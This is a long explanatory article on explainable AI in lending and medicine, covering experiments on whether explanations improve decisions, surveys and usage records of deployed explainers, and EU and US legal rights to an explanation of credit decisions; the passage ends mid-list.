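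One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the explanation was a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used, and that for the biased models it highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

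Explanations did not make up for the accuracy clinicians lost when they used biased models. Clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right on their own. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The researchers estimated the benefit of explaining a biased model at 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so even the upper limit would recover less than two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost.

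Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A heatmap over the bones also shows only indirectly that a model relies on age, whereas an attribution for a loan decision would name the feature. The result is therefore stronger evidence against heatmaps than against lists of features.

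People may respond better to a direct warning. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both AI recommendations and explanations of how fair the recommendations were. The explanations made their decisions fairer. However, the researchers simulated the explanations with a random number generator, so the experiment can't show that a real explainer would produce accurate warnings.

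When the model is usually right, most of the benefit comes from its predictions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images in three stages, with 65 images in each. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own, 15.7 with the model's predictions and 14.3 with explanations that compared the image with parts of earlier images. The last improvement was not significant. The model produced these explanations itself, so they were not post-hoc. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps.

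The ultrasound model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. With explanations, they gave the model's estimate too little weight when it was better than their own about twice as often as they gave it too much weight when it was worse. Some clinicians did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. Those who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, but neither experience nor prior opinions of AI predicted who would benefit, so an employer would struggle to decide in advance which staff should see them.

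### Results across many studies

Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose between two answers, and different groups received different kinds of help. This criterion excludes designs like those of the fraud and ultrasound studies, where the same people worked under every condition, so the meta-analysis is largely a separate check on their results.

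People with AI predictions and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people with predictions alone by only 0.09. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person with both predictions and explanations would outscore a person with no help about 64% of the time and a person with predictions alone about 53% of the time.

Even the small advantage may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias (for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting), 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias, and 0.05 (not significant) in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

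Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the difference between types of explanation was not significant. The plausible range for counterfactuals, from −0.26 to 0.21, includes both a modest harm and a modest benefit. Haag concludes that the type of explanation matters less than how well it fits the task. A counterfactual might help someone plan a new application without helping a loan officer classify the current one.

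### People who have been refused a loan

The refused applicant's task differs from the loan officer's. The applicant needs either to notice an error in the original decision or to find a change that would lead to a better decision.

*Credit where credit is due* (2025), an online experiment by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested whether people could judge when an algorithm-assisted credit decision was wrong. Some errors came from incorrect data and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic, and how well an explanation worked depended on the type of error. Listing the data the algorithm had used made incorrect inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA. Participants welcomed the extra information and became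 more confident in their ability to disagree with the algorithm, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports.

This complicates Huang and Grote's advice to show applicants the data on file. Someone like Aisha, whose debt ratio was wrong because of a clerical error, might feel better informed by a long list and still miss the mistake. A lender may need to ask applicants to check particular figures against their own records, and it should test whether that works.

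*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) examined the common assumption that people prefer advice involving the smallest change. The researchers showed 20 online workers 20 imaginary loan refusals, each with two counterfactuals, and asked which was more acceptable. Participants chose the one closer to the original application 63.81% of the time.

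The researchers take this as evidence that distance is a poor guide to what people want. But they had selected pairs in which the closer counterfactual was also the one they expected to take more effort. Their effort estimates matched only 36% of choices, so distance did better than both the estimates and chance. The estimates were the same for everyone, but participants differed in what they would rather change. When ranking the possible changes, two participants put the loan amount at the same end, but one put credit score next to it and the other put credit score at the opposite end.

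In a second study, with 41 people over two days, the team estimated how hard each person found each change and how large a change that person would consider. A model predicted 84% of choices by first ruling out unacceptable changes and then comparing the effort of the rest. To use this model, a lender would have to ask each applicant about their preferences. The lender would also have to assume that people who are refused a real loan have the same preferences as people imagining a refusal, who never have to carry out the advice.

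Counterfactuals seem to help people understand a model. Choudhury and colleagues cite two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with more than 330 participants, in which people predicted a model's output more accurately with counterfactuals than with causal explanations or no explanation. In another study, described in the medical imaging review, 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual images above LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, people who understand a model better don't necessarily make better decisions, and Haag's results for counterfactuals show no improvement in decisions.

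There is less evidence on whether explanations help people contest a refusal. Huang and Grote argue that people often need legal, statistical or other expert knowledge to recognise a counterfactual as grounds for a complaint. They also point out that the lender has an interest in choosing counterfactuals that don't help the applicant's case. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors are of limited use for contesting a decision, and proposes giving people other evidence, such as signs that their data are wrong. These are arguments rather than experimental results. Neither the FCA's experiment nor the study of preferences measured whether a real applicant got a wrong refusal reversed.

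### Engineers looking for faults

Experiments on debugging are even rarer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to judge image classifiers, some of them defective. Participants failed to identify the defective ones from the explanations and relied mainly on the predicted labels. But the review was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explainer would speed up debugging for an engineer who maintains a credit model and can query it, inspect its training data and compare versions.

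### Why explanations so often fail to help

*AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a 2026 article, argues that explanations can lead people to trust a model too much because they present the evidence in the model's terms and encourage people to look for whatever supports its answer, especially under time pressure. Richer explanations can then increase overreliance (following the model when it is wrong), even if the explanations are incorrect. The article notes that asking people to form their own judgement before they see the advice can reduce the problem. A loan officer could, for example, record a provisional decision before opening the explanation.

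Some studies support this account, including one cited by Nicolson and colleagues in which explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments. The main experiments in this section give it less support. Clinicians who saw a biased model's explanation did no worse than those who saw only its prediction, and the ultrasound explanations had no significant effect on reliance. In both cases, the predictions had already changed people's answers a great deal. Explanations often fail to correct overreliance, but that doesn't show that they usually cause it.

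*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people may sensibly accept an AI's answer if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. In five studies, people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and when they made the AI's mistakes easy to see. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned people more money.

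This would explain the fraud results fairly well. The analysts could not tell from a list of six features whether a purchase was honest, so they still had to examine the transaction, and they had the list to read as well. In lending, a loan officer can check "the model used a debt ratio of 62%" against the applicant's documents, but "Debt ratio: −22 points" is much harder to check. The same reasoning could explain why clinicians missed the biased models, since they had to interpret the heatmap before they could see any sign of bias in it.

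Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that general-purpose explainers didn't fit the analysts' needs, and call for methods designed for specific uses. They also warn that simplified experiments can make explainers look more useful than they are. Many researchers recruit online workers instead of professionals, ask people to predict the model's output instead of making a decision, or measure how much people like an explanation. The fraud analysts became more confident without getting better results, which shows why liking an explanation is a poor measure of its usefulness.

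An experiment can also make overreliance look like success. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anyone who trusted it more would have scored higher, even if they could not recognise bad advice. Studies that include wrong advice are more informative, and their results vary. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

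A lender could avoid most of these faults in a trial with its own staff. It would randomly assign loan officers, rather than applications, to one of three groups: score alone, score with a real explanation, or score with a placebo explanation. Some applications would contain known data errors, at the rate the lender normally finds them. The lender would measure how many errors the officers caught, how long they took and how much their wrong decisions cost. It would need far more than three loan officers to get a clear answer.

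## Surveys and usage records from deployed systems

In a working organisation, staff decide whether to compute an explanation and whom to show it to, whereas in the experiments researchers decided who would see one. Interviews, surveys of financial firms and one cloud provider's job records give some idea of what staff choose.

### Who reads the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 30 of them described how their organisations used explanations of single predictions. The most common readers were engineers and data scientists, who mostly wanted to check a model before releasing it. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most common readers. Few explanations reached the people affected by the decisions.

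The paper lists eight uses of explanations and who reads them. Engineers are the readers in five, and the readers in the other three are loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. One healthcare organisation hoped to show people applying for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, how to correct errors in their forms, but the paper lists engineers as the readers for that use too.

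One company that explained credit models for financial institutions came close to what the refused applicant's lender would need. Before a model launched, risk analysts used Shapley values to check that it relied on the features a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the values to answer questions about a decision. The company hoped to show the values to applicants as reasons, but did not yet do so.

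Bhatt and colleagues give the example "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The company apparently divided the size of each Shapley value by the sum of all the sizes. For the refused applicant in the two-condition loan model, values of −30 and −20 would become 60% for income and 40% for the payment record. If the applicant were instead compared with someone who has only a stable income, income would get 100%. A percentage sounds like a fixed fact about the decision, so an applicant is even less likely to ask what the comparison was.

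The interviewees kept explanations inside the organisation because some took too long to compute, some counterfactuals described people who could not exist, and some explanations might have leaked private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept returning the same few unusual drivers, who influenced everyone's premium.

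Many organisations also treated expert judgement as correct and distrusted explanations that disagreed with it. The company with the credit models found that LIME's explanations clashed with intuition. LIME may well have been wrong, but a faithful explanation of a faulty model, which is what an engineer most needs to see, would clash with intuition too.

These interviews can't show what share of organisations behave this way. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, and about a third of the interviewees in that group came from universities, charities or think tanks. Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led the remaining interviews, with about 20 data scientists who did not yet use such tools. It asked them whether explanations would help with their problems, a question likely to get a yes,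 but their answers were specific. They wanted help with debugging, monitoring and internal audits, and one company needed explanations to respond to customer complaints.

Later work adds little new evidence on whether explanations reach outsiders. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), written after a one-day workshop with the Partnership on AI, repeats that they were not, but it cites the earlier interviews as its source. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about conflicting explanations, so their interviews can't show whether anyone else had started to receive explanations.

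One team at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, met some of the same obstacles. In the public Phabricator task *Investigate Explainer for Revert-Risk model*, engineers discuss adding a KServe explainer to a model that estimates how likely an edit is to be undone. When they ran one of KServe's own examples, the explanation took 14 seconds. TreeSHAP worked with their classifiers, but the explainer would have had to load the whole model, so it would have needed about as much computing power as a second copy. One participant doubted that raw SHAP values would suit readers and suggested rescaling them or grouping them by text, media and user. The task dates from early 2023 and was still open in September 2025.

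### British financial firms

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey the Bank of England ran with the FCA, found that 75% of the 118 firms that responded used AI, and 81% of those used at least one explanation method. The most common methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%). More than half of firms used three or more methods.

These figures do not show how many firms could explain an individual refusal. The Bank describes feature importance as a general ranking of features, which describes the whole model. Bhatt and colleagues use the same term for attributions of a single prediction, and none of their interviewees had deployed a whole-model method. The two sets of results are therefore hard to compare. SHAP can produce either kind of explanation. A firm also counts as using a method if it applies it to just one model, and the median number of AI uses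 was nine across all firms and 39 among large UK banks.

Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, accounted for 32% of the AI uses in the survey, more than three times as many as any other type of model. This is encouraging for a lender that wants repeatable answers, because TreeSHAP can explain these models without random sampling if the lender has the model file. But outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, and a supplier may offer only an endpoint. In the survey, 46% of firms said they partially understood their AI, and 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank attributes the incomplete understanding largely to models from suppliers.

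Dependence on suppliers has grown since then. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part in the next survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 of them answered all the questions. Suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. About a third of respondents said limited transparency held back their use of outside systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

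For an applicant refused credit in March, access to the model version that made the decision matters more than how widely SHAP is used. A lender that buys its credit model may have a complete request log and a working explainer but still be unable to replay the request, because the supplier has since replaced that version. The lender would need a contract that obliges the supplier to keep old versions available.

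Both surveys rely on what firms report about themselves. Firms answering their own regulators have some reason to report more controls rather than fewer, and those with little to report may not answer. The regulators warned that changes in who responded and what the survey covered limit comparisons between years.

Commercial surveys need more caution. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* describes a 2026 survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software. The 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, which doesn't mean they would adopt it. The question was also based on a trade-off that Rudin argues is often absent with tabular data. Another result may be more telling: only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models.

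### What Clarify's customers ran

Hardt and colleagues published a count of the jobs that customers ran on Clarify, Amazon's explanation service, in the first few months after its launch in December 2020. Such counts are rarer than surveys, which record what people say they do. Clarify also measures bias, meaning differences in how a model treats groups of people.

| Type of job | Evaluating a model | Monitoring a live model | Total |
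|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measuring bias | 15% | 21% | 36% |
| Computing explanations | 43% | 21% | 64% |
| Total | 58% | 42% | 100% |

Two-thirds of the explanation jobs were therefore for evaluating models, which fits the earlier finding that engineers were the main readers. Hardt and colleagues take the 42% for monitoring as a sign that customers had reached a mature stage of using machine learning, but this figure may overstate their maturity because monitoring jobs run on a schedule. A customer who checked one model hourly would generate 720 jobs in a 30-day month, while a customer who evaluated a model once before launch would generate one.

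The 64% figure has a similar problem. In March 2021 Amazon built Clarify into AutoPilot, a tool that trains models automatically, and AutoPilot then contributed 54% of the explanation jobs. Many AutoPilot customers may have asked for a model and received an explanation along with it. The records do not show whether anyone opened the results, how many predictions each job explained, or how many customers ran the jobs.

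The lender Zopa, one of two customers the paper describes in detail, gave its underwriters the main features behind each high fraud score. It also used SHAP to validate new versions of the fraud model and to monitor the live one.

The model had several dozen features, so the selection kept the underwriters' list short, but it left out features that counted in the applicant's favour. An underwriter might learn that a new device and a recent change of address had raised the score, but not that a long employment record had lowered it. In the experiments by Jesus and colleagues, fraud analysts saw both kinds of features and still did not decide significantly better than with the score alone. Zopa's use of the explanations shows that a lender found them worth producing, but the paper reports no comparison of underwriters' decisions with and without them.

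The other customer, the German football league, applied Clarify to a model that estimates the chance that a shot will score. One example is a goal Jadon Sancho scored in January 2020, almost a year before Clarify's launch. The model gave the shot a probability of 0.18, about twice the average. Across all shots, the angle and distance to the goal mattered most, but for this one SHAP ranked pressure from defenders first. Hardt and colleagues find this convincing because Sancho had run past every defender. The explanation fits the match, but that alone doesn't show that the model used the pressure value this way. The league could have tested this by raising the value and checking whether the probability fell.

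### Watching for shifts in feature importance

Logged requests are also useful when nobody has complained. A lender can run an explainer over each new batch, average the sizes of the attributions for each feature, and compare the resulting ranking with the one it recorded before launch. It can do this before it knows who repaid. If the model is the same, a change in the ranking means that the explainer's random sampling has produced a different result or that the requests have changed. Different people may be applying, or a fault in the preprocessing code may be altering their data.

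One organisation told Bhatt and colleagues that it could already measure how much each feature had drifted, but wanted to know which of the drifting features had much influence on the model. A large shift in a feature that the model barely uses may need no action.

Clarify compares the two rankings with a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG:

nDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] ÷ [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

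Here fᵢ is the feature in position i of the original ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the new ranking, and a(f) is the feature's importance in the original data. The logarithm gives less weight to lower positions, so first place has a weight of 100%, second place 63% and third place 50%. A score of 1 means the ranking has not changed, and Clarify sends an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

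Suppose that before launch the average attributions were 20 points for income, 12 for debt, 6 for the payment record and 2 for time at the current address. Some possible new rankings would score as follows:

| New order | nDCG | Alert |
|---|---:|---|
| Income, debt, address, payment record | 0.99 | No |
| Debt, income, payment record, address | 0.91 | No |
| Debt, payment record, income, address | 0.85 | Yes |
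| Address, payment record, debt, income | 0.65 | Yes |

The score changes little when features of similar importance swap places, which is sensible because such swaps can happen by chance when an explainer uses sampling. But in this example debt could overtake income as the most important feature without triggering an alert, even though income had been two-thirds more important. The score also doesn't reflect the new sizes, so if debt rose from 12 points to 19 and stayed second, the nDCG would remain exactly 1. A lender would benefit from plotting the averages beside the score.

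In a small batch, a few unusual cases can also set off an alarm. For its bias measures, Clarify guards against this by calculating a 95% confidence interval from the live data and checking whether it overlaps the accepted range. For feature importance, Hardt and colleagues describe only the fixed threshold. They do not report how many alerts led anyone to a real fault.

Averages can hide a problem that affects few people. In the model that penalises the 2% of applicants who used a particular broker, the broker feature's average attribution is about 1.2 points, which would put it last in the ranking above. If the broker's share of applications doubled, the average would rise to about 1.8 and the ranking would stay the same. Monitoring average attributions can help a lender detect a broad change in its applicants, but it is no substitute for replaying individual requests.

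According to DIGIT, only around half of the firms that answered the full questionnaire in the 2026 survey reported any ongoing monitoring, although 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles.

### Google and Amazon step back from hosted explainers

In 2026 Google and Amazon both began to withdraw the explanation services they ran for customers. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026, ending feature development, and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can continue to use it, and Amazon will maintain its security and reliability but does not plan to add features.

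Neither company has given a reason beyond the phrase "After careful consideration" in Amazon's notice. Both direct users to the open-source SHAP library, and Google also suggests LIME.

In both notices, the companies recommend the same methods in another form, which suggests that they still trusted the methods. Demand may have fallen, but neither notice includes usage figures, and the job counts from Clarify's first months are too old to show whether it did.

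A more likely explanation is that a hosted service added too little to free software. AWS describes the SHAP library as "the same engine" that Clarify uses and tells customers that running it directly gives them more flexibility. Another possible reason is that Amazon moved staff and money to generative AI. Amazon still offers a managed service for evaluating language models, though it says this service does not replace explanations for models that use tabular data. Generative AI already made up 56% of the systems in the 2026 British survey.

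Amazon and Google Cloud have also restricted or deprecated features other than explanations. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, Amazon has closed its general monitoring service, which mostly checks data and accuracy, to new customers. Google Cloud deprecated two versions of a data storage feature a month before it deprecated its explainer. It directed customers to other Google products for storage, but to open-source software for explanations.

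After the withdrawals, the lender has to do more of the work. Amazon publishes sample code that computes SHAP values for a deployed model, both for individual predictions and for overall feature importance. In its guide to replacing the monitoring service, Amazon also promises detection of shifts in feature importance, but none of the seven ready-made solutions listed there is described as monitoring them. The standard batch version sends an alert when more than 30% of features have drifted, whether or not the model relies on them. A lender that adopted this version unchanged would again have the problem that Bhatt and colleagues' interviewee described.

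Changing software can also change the explanations. Clarify uses KernelSHAP for every type of model. A lender that moves to the SHAP library can choose TreeSHAP for its decision trees, and may then get different numbers for the same application. Before switching, the lender should run both methods on a sample of logged requests. It should also keep its existing explanations, which Clarify stores as a file of SHAP values for each case. Customers of Google's service have until March 2027 to make the comparison, because they can't run the old explainer after that.

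## Court rulings and legal duties: explanations given to the person affected

The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mostly kept explanations internal, but the law sometimes requires an explanation to be given to the person affected. In the European Union, people can demand an account of how an automated system reached a decision about them. In the United States, a lender must give its main reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model it uses.

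### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what an explanation to the person affected must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated CK as not creditworthy.

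CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more, and lost in 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that D&B had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling.

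CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said D&B should also give CK the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

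The score D&B had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, so NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* infers that the phone company must have received a different one. The Vienna court feared that if recipients could not verify an explanation, any company could supply a false one and the right to information would be useless. It therefore asked the CJEU what the law requires. The CJEU interprets EU law in such cases and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

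### What the CJEU required

The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The CJEU compared the article's language versions and found that "meaningful" can mean useful, relevant, important or easy to understand. It decided that these meanings complement one another, so an explanation has to be both informative and understandable.

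The CJEU reasoned that people can't properly use their Article 22 rights to state their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for the decision. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result.

The words "actually applied" are important for a replay because D&B could not satisfy the duty by describing a calculation with equal weights if a different calculation had led to the refusal. It had to explain how it obtained the real result and account for any difference between that result and the one it had shown CK. If CK's only problem was that she had never seen the profile D&B prepared for the phone company, she could obtain it under the ordinary right to a copy of her data.

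The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation also doesn't excuse giving no explanation. A lender whose model has 1,000 decision trees therefore can't answer an applicant by sending the trees or refuse to answer because there are so many.

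The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This fits the purpose of the right, because an applicant who learns that a debt figure decided the outcome, and what figure would have changed it, can compare the figure with their own records and dispute it. The formula would give most applicants little help with this. However, the judgment leaves the national court free to accept something else, and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes such information only as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

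People can also check whether their data are correct, but the CJEU based that right on the general right of access rather than on the duty to explain the logic. The right of access may be more useful than an explanation to someone like Aisha, whose debt ratio contained a clerical error. She should ask for a copy of her data as well as an explanation.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because a data protection authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

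Commentators disagree about how much the ruling helps. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) welcomes it as a first step towards opening up an industry that has long refused to reveal how it weighs people's data, but notes that consumers still have no direct right to the protected information. *Dun & Bradstreet*, an article from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory because it makes it harder for people to assess a system independently, by excluding in-depth technical information and adding a burdensome balancing procedure.

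The critics are right about independent assessment. CK spent years in several courts before the CJEU ruled, and few people would do that over €10 a month. But most applicants want to know what counted against them, and a lender can usually tell them that without revealing its formula.

### Would a replayed explanation be enough?

If the lender kept the March model, it could replay the refused applicant's request on it and send the applicant SHAP values or a counterfactual. The CJEU did not rule on either method by name, but each leaves out something the court requires.

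| What the applicant should learn | From a SHAP list | From one counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the lender used | Only if the lender lists every feature, including those with a value of zero | Only the data that the example changes |
| How the data affected the score | The points for each feature, relative to a comparison group | The effect of one particular change |
| What different data would have done | Nothing reliable | The new score and decision for that change |
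| The procedure the lender actually applied | The model's part, if the replay used the March model | The same |

An applicant who is given "income −22, payment record −13" can learn which data lowered the score relative to the lender's past applicants, but not which change would have secured the loan. The list also does not reliably show which data the lender used, because a feature that affected the score can get a value of zero.

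The CJEU suggested an explanation similar to "With a stable income, your score would have been 60 and we would have approved the loan." But an applicant who receives only this sentence won't learn that the model also used their payment record, and so can't object if the record is wrong.

The lender can cover both gaps with little extra work. It could send the applicant all the data it used, the score, the cut-off and the results of several altered applications, including some that would still have failed. For the loan model, the three results would be 60 with a stable income, 50 with a clean payment record and 90 with both. The reply should also mention any step outside the model, such as a loan officer's review, because those steps are part of the procedure too. This reply would probably meet the CJEU's standard, and SHAP values would be optional.

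A replay on the June model would not meet the standard, because the lender did not use that model in March. LIME can raise a milder version of the same problem. If its formula imitates the model poorly, the lender has explained a procedure it never used.

#### German courts after the ruling

German courts have since had to decide how much detail is enough. In late 2025 the Wiesbaden Administrative Court ruled on a complaint against SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, by a woman who could not get a loan with her SCHUFA score of 85.96%. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the regional data protection commissioner had accepted SCHUFA's general description of its scoring in 2020. The court disagreed. According to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, abstract or general information is not enough, and SCHUFA must explain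 how it produced this woman's individual profile. The commissioner must now act against SCHUFA but may choose how.

According to the published headnotes to LG Bayreuth (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth held that a credit bureau must explain which input data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence.

The phrase "with what weight" sounds like a request for SHAP values, and a court that uses it might well accept a list of them. The court should then ask which people the credit bureau used for comparison, because a bureau that can choose the comparison group after a complaint arrives could make an awkward factor look unimportant.

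Regulators can also fine companies that explain too little. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a case in which the Hamburg regulator fined a financial company over its automated decisions on credit card applications. Storing model versions seems inexpensive compared with a fine of that size.

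### Decisions that involve a person

The duty in Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions that a machine makes alone. In an earlier case about SCHUFA in 2023, the CJEU broadened this category by holding that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. This is why D&B, which only supplied an assessment, had to explain it.

If a loan officer at the refused applicant's lender actually weighs each case, the decision may fall outside the rule. In a decision published in the Bavarian legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the court dismissed a claim for information about a scoring algorithm. It held that the company had no duty to explain the logic where no automated decision under Article 22 existed, and that the company could also rely on trade secrecy. In an Austrian case that reached the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof,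 2026), the lower court had read the rule more broadly, so that it is enough for the score to be decisive for whether a contract goes ahead.

A newer law largely removes this problem for consumer loans. Article 18(8) of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). The explanation has to come from the lender, so a lender that buys its scores will need its supplier's help.

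### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* creates another right to an explanation. It applies when all of the following are true:

- An organisation uses a high-risk AI system from the list in Annex III of the Act and makes a decision on the basis of its output. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.
- The decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
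- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives them the same right.

The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies even when the machine did not decide alone, so it covers cases that the GDPR may miss. It also covers parts of the process that an explainer cannot describe, such as what the loan officer did with the score.

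The right to an explanation under Article 86 might extend to a phone contract. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or meet credit obligations, which would fit the assessment of CK. It's less clear whether D&B or the phone company would owe the explanation, because Article 86 places the duty on the organisation that uses the system, and D&B ran the assessment but the phone company made the decision.

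#### When the right begins

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate starting date. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force a few days earlier, left Article 86 unchanged. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk, and the duties of the companies that build and use them, now apply from 2 December 2027.

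The right to an explanation therefore formally applies already, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules do not yet apply. An applicant could argue that the lender must explain its decision now because Annex III already lists credit scoring. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's reading seems stronger, because Article 86 covers only systems that are both listed and high-risk. The Act also exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category, and the test for those exemptions is among the postponed rules. Neither the omnibus nor the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline addresses this question, so it may remain open until a court or the Commission settles it.

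Under the European Union's omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt a credit model launched in 2026 from Article 86 even in 2028. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Fitting the same type of model to newer data arguably leaves the design unchanged, although it can change the reasons for individual decisions.

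For most refused borrowers in the EU, Article 86 will add little in the near future. The Consumer Credit Directive already entitles them to an explanation, and under its last condition, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide that right. Article 86 could matter more in areas such as hiring and education, where people often make the final decision and no equivalent of the directive exists.

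### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

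The official commentary to Regulation B advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender has to name the factors it actually scored but need not explain how they counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. An American applicant may be told less than the CJEU would require, since a letter listing four such reasons does not show what would have changed the decision.

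A lender with a complex model can derive these reasons from attributions in four steps:

1. It computes an attribution for each feature against a chosen comparison group.
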